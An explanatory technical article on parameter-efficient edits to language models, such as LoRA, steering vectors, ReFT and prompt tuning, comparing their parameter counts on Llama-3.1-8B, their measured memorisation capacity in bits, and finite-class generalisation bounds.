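# How the size of a model edit affects how well it generalises

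## What is a model edit, and how many numbers does one contain?

A model edit is a deliberate change to the behaviour of a trained language model. It alters either the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, or its activations, which are the numbers the model computes for each piece of text. Edits vary enormously in size. Retraining every weight of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, means choosing about 8 billion numbers, while adding one vector to its activations means choosing only 4,096. An engineer can train either edit on the same examples, and researchers disagree about how much the difference in size affects the model's behaviour on inputs outside the training set.

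### Inside the model

Llama is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The length of this list is the model's width, which is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. The vector then passes through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Both parts compute something from the vector and add the result back to it. The running vector for each token is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

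Nearly all the weights are in matrices. A weight matrix W takes a vector of length d_in, returns one of length d_out, and contains d_in × d_out numbers. Each Llama layer has seven weight matrices: query, key, value and output in attention, and gate, up and down in the MLP.

### How training chooses the numbers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model a question x and a finished answer y, and raises the probability of each token of y. It minimises −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where π is the model's probability for a token given the question and the earlier tokens. Every token has equal weight in the sum, including wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

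In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, the model writes its own answers. A program checks each one, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. *DéjàQ* (2026) writes the quantity to maximise as the average of r(x, y) − β·KL(π‖π_ref), where r is the reward and the second term penalises moving away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The penalty is optional, and Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, left it out of one set of mathematics experiments and set β to 0.001 in another.

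KL divergence, the measure inside that penalty, compares two sets of probabilities: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)]. It is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose the original model answers "yes" half the time and the edited model 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.53 bits with the edited model as p, but 0.74 bits with the original as p. Papers differ in which order they use. The *DéjàQ* formula puts the model in training first, whereas Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, put the original first when they measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model.

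### The main kinds of edit

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. It replaces each weight matrix W with W + ΔW, where ΔW can be any matrix of the same shape. The numbers that a method can change during training are its trainable parameters. The other methods have far fewer of these, and most keep the original weights fixed (frozen) and train only a small set of added ones.

Low-rank adaptation (*LoRA*, 2021) restricts ΔW to a product BA, where B is tall and thin (d_out × r), A is short and wide (r × d_in), and r is the rank. The new matrix is W + BA. At rank 1, A is a single row that measures how much of one pattern the incoming vector contains, and B is a single column that the edit adds to the output in proportion to that amount. Higher ranks add more such pairs. The edit contains r × (d_in + d_out) numbers per matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 1, that is 8,192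 numbers, compared with 16.8 million for an unrestricted ΔW.

*LoRA-XS* (2024) cuts this further by taking the two thin matrices from the frozen model itself. It uses a singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into input and output directions ordered by strength, and trains only a small r × r matrix R in between. In the notation of Morris and colleagues the result is W + UΣRVᵀ, where U, Σ and V hold the top r directions and their strengths. The cost is r² per matrix, however wide the model. At rank 1, R is one number, and all the edit can do to a matrix is turn its strongest direction up or down. (TinyLoRA, Morris and colleagues' own method, goes lower still by sharing numbers between matrices.)

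Many networks also add a constant vector b, called a bias, after multiplying by a matrix, so the output is Wx + b. Bias-only training changes b and keeps W fixed. *BitFit* (2021) trained the biases of BERT, an earlier language model, along with a new classification layer for each task, and reported results comparable to full fine-tuning. Biases make up less than 0.1% of BERT's parameters.

A steering vector does much the same thing to the residual stream. It changes the activation h at a chosen layer to h + αv, where v is a fixed vector and α is its strength. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, call their vectors "virtual bias terms". They compute each vector without training, by running the model on a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" and subtracting one set of activations from the other. They then add the difference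 to the activations when the model processes other text. The method relies on the observation, summarised in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), that models represent many recognisable concepts, such as truthfulness and refusal, as directions in activation space. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained their vectors instead. They put one at the end of every layer and trained them all by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers to mathematics problems.

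Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, also changes h, but the change depends on h itself. The main version in *ReFT* (2024) computes h + Pᵀ(Mh + b − Ph). The r rows of P pick out r directions in the residual stream. Subtracting Ph removes the old values along those directions, Mh + b supplies new ones, and the rest of h is unchanged. For a model of width d, P and M have r × d entries each and b has r, so each intervention contains r(2d + 1) numbers. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) instead gives 2rn + 1 for width n, which is the same at rank 1 and r − 1 lower at higher ranks. The same paper counts a steering vector as n + 1 numbers, presumably the vector and its strength.

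Prompt tuning leaves the model's layers unchanged and adds trained vectors to the input. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, place a few of these vectors before the vectors for the real text. They act like extra words in the prompt, but don't correspond to real words. The number of trained values is the width times the number of added vectors.

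Rank-one fact edits aim more narrowly to replace one stored association with another. ROME, the method of *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), changes one fact at a time by adding a rank-one matrix Δ to one MLP matrix W. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) expresses the goal as (W + Δ)k ≈ v, where k is the input that represents the subject and v is an output that leads to the new fact. The update has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA, but it is calculated for one fact rather than trained on a dataset.

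### Counting the numbers in Llama-3.1-8B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the dimensions: 32 layers, a width of 4,096, an inner MLP width of 14,336, and 32 attention heads that share 8 key/value heads. Each head handles 4,096 ÷ 32 = 128 numbers, so the key and value matrices each return 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers.

The query and output matrices are therefore 4,096 × 4,096, the key and value matrices 4,096 × 1,024, and the three MLP matrices 4,096 × 14,336 or the reverse. Together they hold 218,103,808 weights per layer, or 6,979,321,856 over 32 layers. The model also has two vocabulary matrices, one to turn tokens into vectors and one to turn final vectors into token scores. Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* gives the vocabulary size as 128,256 tokens, so each of these matrices holds 525,336,576 weights. Another 266,240 scaling factors, two sets per layer and one at the end, bring the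 total to 8,030,261,248, which matches the "8B" in the model's name.

A rank-1 LoRA has d_in + d_out numbers for each weight matrix it edits, which comes to 2 × 8,192 + 2 × 5,120 + 3 × 18,432 = 81,920 numbers per layer.

| Edit to Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic | Numbers in the edit |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA-XS, rank 1, all layer matrices | 7 × 32 | 224 |
| Steering vector, one layer | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| ReFT, rank 1, one layer | 2 × 4,096 + 1 | 8,193 |
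| Rank-one fact edit, one MLP matrix | 14,336 + 4,096 | 18,432 |
| Prompt tuning, 5 extra vectors | 5 × 4,096 | 20,480 |
| ReFT, rank 4, one layer | 4 × 8,193 | 32,772 |
| Steering vectors, every layer | 32 × 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Bias-only, all layer matrices | 32 × 43,008 | 1,376,256 |
| LoRA, rank 1, all layer matrices | 32 × 81,920 | 2,621,440 |
| Full fine-tuning | sum above | 8,030,261,248 |

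The usual figure for rank-1 LoRA on this model is 3 million, from *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines. It seems to differ from the entry here because it includes the output vocabulary matrix, which would add 4,096 + 128,256 = 132,352 numbers and bring the count to 2.75 million. The company also reports 0.70 billion parameters for LoRA at rank 256 on all matrices, which supports this reading because the layer matrices alone would give 0.67 billion.

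The bias-only row is partly hypothetical, because models of this design seem to have no biases in these matrices. Biases are turned off for both attention and MLP in a Hugging Face configuration file for a smaller Llama-type model. The engineer would first have to add a bias to each of the seven matrices, with one number per output, or 43,008 numbers per layer.

Storing the fact edit takes 18,432 numbers, but ROME trains only the 4,096 in v. If we count only trainable parameters, the edit should be grouped with the single steering vector.

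None of these counts measures how much computation an edit adds when the model runs. In *On representation steering*, Wu (2025) objects to loose claims that steering takes little computation, and points out that an ordinary written prompt of 400 tokens, which has no trainable parameters, adds well under 1% to the computation once the context reaches a few thousand tokens.

### Three meanings of "generalises"

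Suppose someone trains an edit on grade-school word problems. In-distribution generalisation is success on new problems of that kind. Out-of-distribution generalisation is success on a different kind, such as competition mathematics. Locality is whether the model still does everything else as it did before, such as writing code, recalling facts and following instructions.

An edit can do well on one of these and badly on another. Sinii and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, once by full fine-tuning and once with a steering vector in each layer. Full fine-tuning scored higher on unseen GSM8K problems, with 76.5% against 70.4% for the vectors. The vectors scored higher on MATH, a harder set, with 22.8% against 16.9%. Full fine-tuning did better when they trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K, with 52.1% against 45.2%, so smaller edits don't always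 transfer better to a different problem set.

Neither test covers locality, which needs separate measurements on unrelated material. Turner and colleagues found that a steering vector for weddings helped GPT-2-XL, an older model, to predict sentences about weddings and left its predictions of other sentences about as good as before. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on new tasks and then tested it on benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge and programming. SFT and reinforcement learning could reach similar scores on the new task, but SFT damaged performance on the benchmarks much more.

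### Why size might matter, and why it might not

The simplest argument for small edits is that they have fewer ways to fit the training examples by accident. Rank-1 LoRA-XS on Llama-3.1-8B has 224 numbers. Stored at 16 bits each, they take up 3,584 bits, so there are at most 2^3,584 different edited models. Suppose someone chose the "correct" answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. There are 2^10,000 possible sets of answers, and the edited models can reproduce only a tiny fraction of them, so almost certainly none would fit the chosen set. If an edit of this size does fit 10,000 real answers, it has probably captured some regularity in the data. Full fine-tuning can set about 128 billion bits, far more than 10,000, so this argument can't rule out an accidental fit there.

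Lester and colleagues argue that a tuned prompt has less room to memorise particular words and chance correlations because the language model is frozen. They trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, where prompt tuning scored 94.8 and full fine-tuning 94.9 on F1, a measure of overlap with the right answer. Of the six other datasets they tested, prompt tuning had a large lead on only one, a set of questions from school textbooks (66.8 to 54.3). On the other five, the differences were under two points and went both ways, and their average very slightly favours full fine-tuning.

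Large networks often generalise well despite having far more parameters than training examples. Morris and colleagues report an example, even though their paper argues for tiny edits. Full fine-tuning of a Qwen model on 8,523 hard mathematics problems changed 7.6 billion weights, nearly 900,000 for each problem. The resulting model averaged 55.2% over six mathematics benchmarks, against 40.3% for the untrained model and 54.6% for an edit of 100,352 numbers. The full fine-tuning score comes from another group's runs, so its small lead means little. Still, full fine-tuning did not cause the collapse on new problems that a simple count of parameters would lead one to expect. One likely reason is that training starts from the original weights and moves in small steps, rather than picking at random among all the settings that fit the examples. The settings it ends on may matter more than the number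 it could have reached.

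## How is the range of changes open to an edit method measured?

In learning theory, a method's hypothesis class is the set of all edited models it could produce. This class is small for rank-1 LoRA-XS and vast for full fine-tuning, which can produce every LoRA-XS edit of the same model. Counting trainable parameters is the simplest but crudest way to compare the sizes of two classes. Researchers have also tried excluding redundant parameters, counting bits, finding how many parameters a task needs, and measuring how much random data an edit can store. These measures can differ more than tenfold for the same edit.

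### Parameters and degrees of freedom

A parameter count can overstate the range of possible edits, because different parameter values sometimes produce the same edit. For example, a rank-1 LoRA update is a column B times a row A. If we double every number in B and halve every number in A, the product BA stays the same, and so does the edited model. One of the parameters is therefore redundant.

This redundancy grows with rank. For any invertible r × r matrix G, (BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA, and we can choose the r² entries of G almost freely. A rank-r update to an m × n matrix therefore has r(m + n) trainable parameters but only r(m + n) − r² = r(m + n − r) degrees of freedom, or independent ways to vary.

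The correction is usually tiny. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it lowers the count from 8,192 to 8,191 at rank 1, and from 131,072 to 130,816 at rank 16. It matters when the rank is close to the size of the matrix. At rank 4,096, the two LoRA matrices hold 33.6 million numbers, twice as many as the matrix they update, while the formula gives 16.8 million, the number of entries in an unrestricted ΔW. For a model of width n, a steering vector and its strength have n + 1 numbers but only n degrees of freedom, because doubling the strength and halving the vector leaves the edit unchanged.

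Some degrees of freedom can change a model much more than others, but counting them gives each the same weight. Turning a matrix's strongest direction up or down, as LoRA-XS does at rank 1, takes one degree of freedom. So does changing one entry of one bias vector, which will usually affect the model far less. The count also leaves out precision. A number stored in 32 bits can take many more values than one stored in 16, but each counts as one degree of freedom.

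### Description length

Description length is the number of bits needed to describe the edit to someone who already has the frozen model, so it takes precision into account.

TinyLoRA, from Morris and colleagues, shows how short a description can be. It replaces the small matrix R of LoRA-XS with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices, v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …, and trains only the coefficients v₁, v₂, …, which many of the model's matrices can share. One such edit to a Qwen model had 13 numbers of 16 bits each, for a total of 208 bits (26 bytes). The recipient also needs the random matrices, but can regenerate them from a seed (the starting value of a random number generator) that doesn't depend on the training data. At the same precision, a rank-1 LoRA on all the layer matrices of Llama-3.1-8B takes 42 million bits (about 5 megabytes), and full fine-tuning takes 16 gigabytes.

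Counting bits makes it possible to compare a few precise numbers with many rough ones. Morris and colleagues did this for edits of under a kilobyte to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. To their surprise, 32-bit numbers gave better results than 16-bit ones at the same file size, even though only half as many fit. Results were also better when matrices at a similar depth shared numbers, whatever their type, than when only matrices of the same type did. Two files of the same size can therefore differ in how useful a change they can hold.

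File size is only an upper limit on the information in an edit. Many different files may produce the same behaviour, and training may never reach most of them.

### Intrinsic dimension

In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) asked how many free numbers it takes to solve a task. They start with a toy problem in which someone must choose 1,000 numbers so that the first hundred add up to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. This sets only ten conditions, so from any solution the numbers can move in 990 independent directions without breaking one. Li and colleagues define the intrinsic dimension as the number of remaining directions, 1,000 − 990 = 10.

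Nobody can work out the conditions for a real neural network by algebra, so they estimate the number by experiment:

1. Take the network's D starting weights, θ₀, and freeze them.
2. Generate a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, and freeze it too. Each column is a random direction in which the weights can move together.
3. Set the weights to θ₀ + Pz and train only z, a list of d numbers that all start at zero.
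4. Repeat with larger values of d until the network reaches 90% of the score that it gets when all D weights can change. This value of d is the intrinsic dimension, written d₉₀.

A three-dimensional example shows why this can work. Suppose the solutions form a line. A random line through the starting point will almost certainly miss it, but a random plane will almost certainly cross it. The solutions have dimension 1, so the search needs 3 − 1 = 2 free directions. The argument is exact if the set of solutions is flat, but isn't guaranteed to hold if it is curved. Li and colleagues chose 90% of the full score as the threshold because the dimension needed to reach the full score varied widely with tiny changes in accuracy.

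A network of 199,210 weights that recognises handwritten digits had a d₉₀ of about 750. Across 20 versions of the network with different widths and depths, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but d₉₀ varied by a factor of only 1.33. Nearly every additional weight added one more way to vary a solution without spoiling it.

Memorising random labels for 50,000 digit images raised d₉₀ to 190,000, or 3.8 numbers per label. Accuracy here had to be measured on the training images, since nobody can predict random labels for new ones. The network's design also mattered. A convolutional network, which detects local patterns in an image, needed 290 numbers for ordinary digits and 1,400 when the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way. The plain network needed 750 in both cases.

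Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the method to pretrained language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Their θ₀ is the set of pretrained weights, so adding Pz to θ₀ is a model edit with d trainable parameters. For RoBERTa-Large, a successor to BERT, an ordinary random matrix with d = 1,000 would have taken up 1.42 terabytes, so they used a structured random transform that doesn't require storing the whole matrix. They also tried a version that uses some of the d parameters as scaling factors, one for each layer.

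One task was MRPC, which has about 3,700 training pairs and where the model classifies whether two sentences mean the same thing. RoBERTa-Large reached the 90% mark with 207 numbers when the edit included layer scaling and 322 when it didn't. BERT-Base, an older and smaller model, needed 1,608 with layer scaling and 1,861 without. On a similar task with 363,000 pairs of questions, RoBERTa-Large needed 774.

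Aghajanyan and colleagues found that larger models generally needed fewer trained numbers on MRPC, across more than a dozen existing models, and they report the same trend on other datasets. The models differed in training method as well as size, because training a whole family of RoBERTa models would have cost too much. They also retrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and found that d₉₀ on six datasets kept falling as pretraining went on. They interpret pretraining as giving the model a way to compress language tasks, so that d measures the description length of a task given the model, and they used this idea to derive bounds on generalisation. Morris and colleagues found the same relation to size in Qwen2.5 models trained by reinforcement learning, where larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get within 95% of their best performance.

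RoBERTa reached 90% of its full fine-tuning score by training only 200 parameters, but this result is less dramatic than it sounds. Aghajanyan and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 85% with full fine-tuning, which sets the target at 76.5%. On a balanced yes-or-no test, guessing scores 50%, so the small edit would need only about three-quarters of full fine-tuning's improvement over guessing.

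An edit of 207 numbers could still memorise the training answers, because at 32 bits each the numbers take up 6,624 bits, and the 3,700 yes-or-no labels need at most 3,700. The evidence that the edit learned something general is therefore its score on new sentence pairs. *Memorization for Good* (2023) shows that memorisation is possible at this sort of size. GPT-2 perfectly memorised random orderings of bytes when trained in a random subspace with only 1,000 free parameters. A randomly initialised model of the same design couldn't do this efficiently with 1,000 parameters, so pretraining seems to make it easier to memorise arbitrary data as well as to learn useful things.

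Intrinsic dimension is a property of a task and a frozen model together, and it doesn't measure everything an edit method could do. The experimental value is only an upper bound, as Aghajanyan and colleagues point out, because well-chosen directions may need fewer numbers than random directions to solve the task. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) returns to the idea behind the toy problem and defines intrinsic dimension as a generalised co-dimension, which in the simplest case is the number of weights minus the dimension of the set of solutions.

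### How many bits can an edit memorise?

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures storage directly by training a model on sequences of random tokens and then checking how much better than chance it predicts them. With ordinary text, a model could get better at predicting a sentence either by storing it or by learning English. A random sequence has no pattern to learn and gives no clue to any other sequence, so any improvement must come from storage.

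GPT-style models trained from scratch stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers doubled the file size but raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Most of the bits in a model file therefore hold no information that this method can detect.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) applied the same test to edits of a frozen model. They built each sequence by picking 64 tokens at random from a list of 2,048. Specifying one token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

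A model that gives a token the probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits. This comes to 11 bits when p is 1/2,048, one bit when p is 1/2, and almost none when the model is nearly certain. The sum over all 64 tokens is the codelength ℓ(x) of the sequence x. The memorised bits are

m(x) = max(0, 704 − ℓ(x)),

and adding them up over the training set gives the total. If an edited model can encode a sequence in 100 bits, for instance, the edit has memorised 604 bits of it.

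The frozen model predicts random sequences worse than a uniform guess does, because it was trained on real text. Tan and colleagues pretrained their main model, which has 2.2 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. It needed 1,165 bits to encode an average random sequence, 461 more than a uniform guess. An edit must remove that excess before any of its storage counts.

To measure an edit's capacity, the researchers trained the same kind of edit on larger and larger datasets. The total number of bits memorised should rise at first and then level off once the edit is full, and the largest total is the edit's capacity. They trained a rank-16 LoRA on 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 sequences, which contain 1.4, 2.9 and 5.8 million bits. After 128,000 training steps, it had stored 620,000, 620,000 and 653,000 bits, so four times as much data added only about 5%. As a check, they also scored 1,024 random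 sequences that the model had never seen, and found less than a quarter of a memorised bit per sequence in every run.

A plateau could also mean that training stopped too early, so they measured at several points between 16,000 and 256,000 steps. The early readings were 14 to 34% below the final ones. By the end, doubling the training time added only 2 to 7%, and the methods ranked in the same order throughout. The table gives their results for the 2.2-million-parameter model. The last column is the parameter count multiplied by the final rate.

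| Edit | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter, 16,000 steps | Bits per parameter, 256,000 steps | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2,215,488 | 3.04 | 3.95 | 8,750,000 |
| LoRA, rank 16, all matrices | 196,608 | 2.91 | 3.40 | 668,000 |
| LoRA, rank 5, MLP only | 38,400 | 2.61 | 3.06 | 118,000 |
| LoRA, rank 3, all matrices | 36,864 | 2.42 | 2.99 | 110,000 |
| LoRA, rank 8, attention only | 36,864 | 1.35 | 2.03 | 75,000 |
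| LoRA, rank 1, all matrices | 12,288 | 1.70 | 2.39 | 29,000 |
| Prompt tuning, 190 vectors | 36,480 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 7,000 |

The figure for full fine-tuning is close to the 3.83 bits per parameter that Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues found for whole models at the same precision, which suggests that the test works in the new setting. All the LoRA edits store less per parameter. Each LoRA parameter takes 32 bits, so the rank-1 edit takes up 393,000 bits but stores about 29,000 bits of training data.

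Prompt tuning has three times as many parameters as the rank-1 LoRA but stores less than a quarter as much. This result comes from a single run on 64 sequences, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the gap is very large. Tan and colleagues note a proof that a fairly short prompt can, in principle, make a transformer memorise a lot of data, but ordinary training evidently didn't find such a prompt.

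Capacity grows faster with rank than the parameter count does. Going from rank 1 to rank 16 multiplies the parameters by 16 and the stored bits by almost 23. Redundant parameters can't explain the difference, because the r² correction for them takes about 2% off the count at rank 16 and almost nothing at rank 1. Rank 16's advantage in bits per parameter therefore grows slightly if we count degrees of freedom instead.

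These are all lower bounds. Tan and colleagues used one optimiser and one training schedule, and longer training was still raising the figures slightly. The formula also ignores partial learning. In some runs on very large datasets, an edit to Qwen2.5-0.5B reduced the codelength of unseen random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840, because the edited model had learned that the tokens were random. But no training sequence's codelength had fallen below 704 bits, so the formula gave zero.

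On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a rank-1 LoRA stored 2.00 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, and the figure was still rising. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, it rose from 2.22 at 16,000 steps to 2.53 at 64,000. Three models from the older Pythia family gave between 0.73 and 1.32. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 10 megabytes of incompressible data if it stores 2 bits per parameter, but the largest model in the study has 1.5 billion parameters. They also didn't test steering vectors, ReFT or anything as small as TinyLoRA.

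### Why equal counts give unequal capacity

Three of the LoRA edits in the table have about 37,000 parameters each. The one on the MLP matrices stored 3.06 bits per parameter, and the one on the attention matrices stored 2.03. The MLP edit stored more with every random seed and at every length of training.

Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because an MLP edit changes the vector for a token directly. An attention edit has to work through averages over earlier tokens and the weights in those averages. Changing the vector directly should be easier when the task is to produce a particular random token at a particular position. The gap was wider on Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 2.27 bits for MLP and 0.53 for attention at roughly equal counts. Some of that gap may come from the training settings, since the attention edit stored nothing when they tripled the learning rate.

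The choice of frozen model can affect how much an edit stores even more than the edit's placement does. Tan and colleagues attached the same rank-16 LoRA to three models of the same shape. After 64,000 steps, it stored 2.80 bits per parameter on the model pretrained on Wikipedia, 2.13 on the one pretrained on artificial sequences, and 0.71 on the one with random weights. An edit may therefore need the features that pretraining builds.

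The edit was actually limited by how high a score the random model could give a token. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. In the random model, the highest score any token could get was about 3.8, while the other 2,047 stayed near zero. The highest possible probability was therefore e^3.8/(e^3.8 + 2,047), or about 2%. Encoding a token with that probability takes between five and six bits, so the edit could save at most about half of the 11 bits, however well it had learned the sequence.

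They then added one trainable number that multiplied all the scores. Capacity on the random model rose from 0.71 to 3.23 bits per parameter, or about half a million bits in total. One parameter can't store that much, but it removed a limit on what the other 196,608 could express. With the same scaling number, the two pretrained models reached 2.96 and 2.69. These were single runs, but four other LoRA edits also stored 2 to 31% more on the random model. This may be because a pretrained model makes confident predictions about random tokens, which the edit has to overturn first.

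So pretraining doesn't seem to create room for arbitrary data, at least in a model this small. This doesn't conflict with Aghajanyan and colleagues' findings, because they measured useful language tasks. Pretraining can greatly reduce the information needed to describe a paraphrase task without making room for more random tokens.

Even for fully trained models, the number of bits stored per parameter depends on the test. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) trained small transformers to memorise a table that assigns a random number to each pair of numbers. Fully trained models stored 2.9 bits per parameter. When the inner layers stayed random and only the embeddings could change, the models stored 0.4 bits per trainable parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimated about 0.8 bits per parameter for fully trained transformers that learned random labels.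 We therefore can't apply a figure such as 2 or 3.6 bits to every edit, model and dataset.

### Phone numbers, false facts and long texts

Random tokens give a clean measurement, but people usually want an edit to hold something they can retrieve. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, trained LoRA edits on two 8-billion-parameter models. The datasets were a made-up phone book and a set of false statements that contradict facts already stored in the model, such as "Paris is in Italy". They varied the rank from 2 to 1,024 and the amount of training material from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens.

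Higher-rank edits recalled more, and at each rank recall got worse once the researchers added data beyond a certain point. This agrees with the random-token results, but the efficiency findings do not. Back and colleagues measured efficiency as the largest amount of material an edit could recall above a set accuracy, divided by the edit's number of parameters. This ratio peaked at low ranks and then declined, whereas Tan and colleagues found that storage per parameter rose from rank 1 to rank 16. The two studies differ in their models, data and scoring, and much of Back and colleagues' range lies above rank 16. Dataset size may also contribute. If an edit can already hold all 20,000 tokens, a higher rank adds parameters without increasing the amount stored.

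They also split a phone book of 64,000 tokens among several small LoRA edits with the same total number of parameters as one large edit. The small edits stayed accurate, while the phone book exceeded the large edit's capacity. But the researchers told the system which small edit to use for each question, which gave it extra information. On a different test, about scientific papers, accuracy dropped substantially when the system had to choose the edit itself, and could be lower than with a single edit.

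The form of the training data also made a big difference to how well the edited model could use the facts in it. On the test about papers, a LoRA edit to Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.19 after training on the original text and 5.89 after training on questions and answers about the same text.

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, looked at word-for-word recall, again with two 8-billion-parameter models. They fitted a formula to the drop in average loss, the quantity that SFT minimises:

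ΔL = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b,

where r is the rank, ℓ is the length of the text in tokens, and C, α, β and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. Higher ranks reduce the loss more, and longer texts are harder. The formula explained more than 98% of the variation in every setting. The fit leaves out runs where the final loss was already below about 0.69, so it doesn't cover texts that the edit had nearly mastered.

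A low average loss didn't guarantee that the model could recite the text. Models often write by choosing the most probable token each time. If the right token has a probability above one half, the model is certain to choose it, because no other token can be more probable. Below one half, another token may be more probable, and one wrong choice can lead to errors in everything that follows. In one set of experiments, a single position accounted for 28% of all first errors, and raising the rank didn't fix such positions.

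The same gap affects counts of memorised bits. Suppose an edit raises the probability of every correct token in a random 64-token sequence from 1/2,048 to 1/4. This saves 9 of the 11 bits needed for each token, so the edit is counted as memorising 576 of the sequence's 704 bits. The model might still get the first token wrong when asked for the sequence. The count measures the information in the edit, and this may be much more than anyone can recover by asking the model for the text.

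Xu and colleagues then changed the training so that it ignored tokens whose probability was already above one half. At rank 128 on Qwen3-8B, ordinary SFT got 40% of random tokens right, averaged over texts of 50 to 10,000 tokens, and the new method got all of them right. The edit had the same matrices and number of parameters in both cases, so ordinary training had left most of the available capacity unused. This is a strong reason to treat any measured capacity as a lower bound.

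They also ran a small test of whether an edit learns a rule or only the examples. They trained Qwen3-8B on 500 pairs of numbers, x and y, with the answer 3x + 5y + 7, then tested it on 100 of those pairs and 100 new ones. After ordinary SFT, the rank-1 edit got 83% of the old pairs right and 19% of the new ones. The rank-4 edit got 99% and 46%, and the rank-16 edit got 100% and 41%. The rank-1 edit, which had the least capacity, memorised the least but was also the worst at applying the rule to new pairs.

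## Does a smaller set of possible edits guarantee better generalisation?

A small set of possible edits gives a limited guarantee. If an edit method can produce few enough edited models, an edit that does well on the training problems will very probably do almost as well on new problems of the same kind. The guarantee limits the gap between the scores on training and new problems, but doesn't ensure that either score is high. It weakens quickly as edits get larger, and even a rank-1 LoRA is usually far too large for the guarantee to be useful.

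### The finite-class bound

Start with one edit that someone fixes before seeing any training problems. Imagine that the edited model can solve 70% of all grade-school maths problems. On a random sample it might score 75% by luck, just as a fair coin can land heads more than half the time. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the probability of such luck. For a sample of m problems,

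P(sample accuracy − true accuracy ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2mε²).

GSM8K has 7,500 training problems. The probability that this one edit scores at least 10 points too high on them (ε = 0.1) is therefore at most e^(−150), or about 7 × 10^(−66).

But training searches for an edit that scores well on these same problems, so it may find one that did so by luck. The 13-number TinyLoRA edit takes 208 bits, which allows for 2^208 different edits, or about 4 × 10^62. The probability that at least one of them scores 10 points above its true accuracy is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound). Multiplying the number of edits by the probability for each gives about 0.003. So there is at least a 99.7% probability that no edit scores 10 points above its true accuracy, however training chooses among them.

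The same steps work for any number of bits B. We choose an acceptable probability of failure, δ, and set the sum equal to it:

2^B · e^(−2mε²) = δ.

Taking logarithms and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound, also known as the Occam bound:

ε = √[(B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m].

The table uses m = 7,500 and δ = 0.05, so each guarantee holds with a probability of at least 95%.

| Edit | Bits | Largest gap, in percentage points |
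|---|---|---|
| One edit fixed in advance | 0 | 1.4 |
| TinyLoRA, 13 numbers | 208 | 9.9 |
| TinyLoRA, 120 numbers | 1,920 | 29.8 |
| LoRA, rank 1, on Llama-3.1-8B (16 bits per number) | 41,943,040 | about 4,400 |

Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so the bound in the last row rules nothing out. Learning theorists call such a bound vacuous. With 7,500 training problems, the bound is below 100 points only for edits of less than about 21,600 bits, or 1,350 numbers of 16 bits each. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 points for the rank-1 LoRA would take about 1.45 billion training problems.

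Even a non-vacuous bound can be of little use. The Qwen model that Morris and colleagues edited scored 76% on GSM8K before training. On problems outside the training set, the 13-number edit raised this to 91% and the 120-number edit raised it to 95%. If each edited model scored about the same on the training problems as on these, the bound would guarantee 81% for the smaller edit, which is better than the original model. It would guarantee only 65% for the larger edit, which is worse than the original model, even though the larger edit did better in practice.

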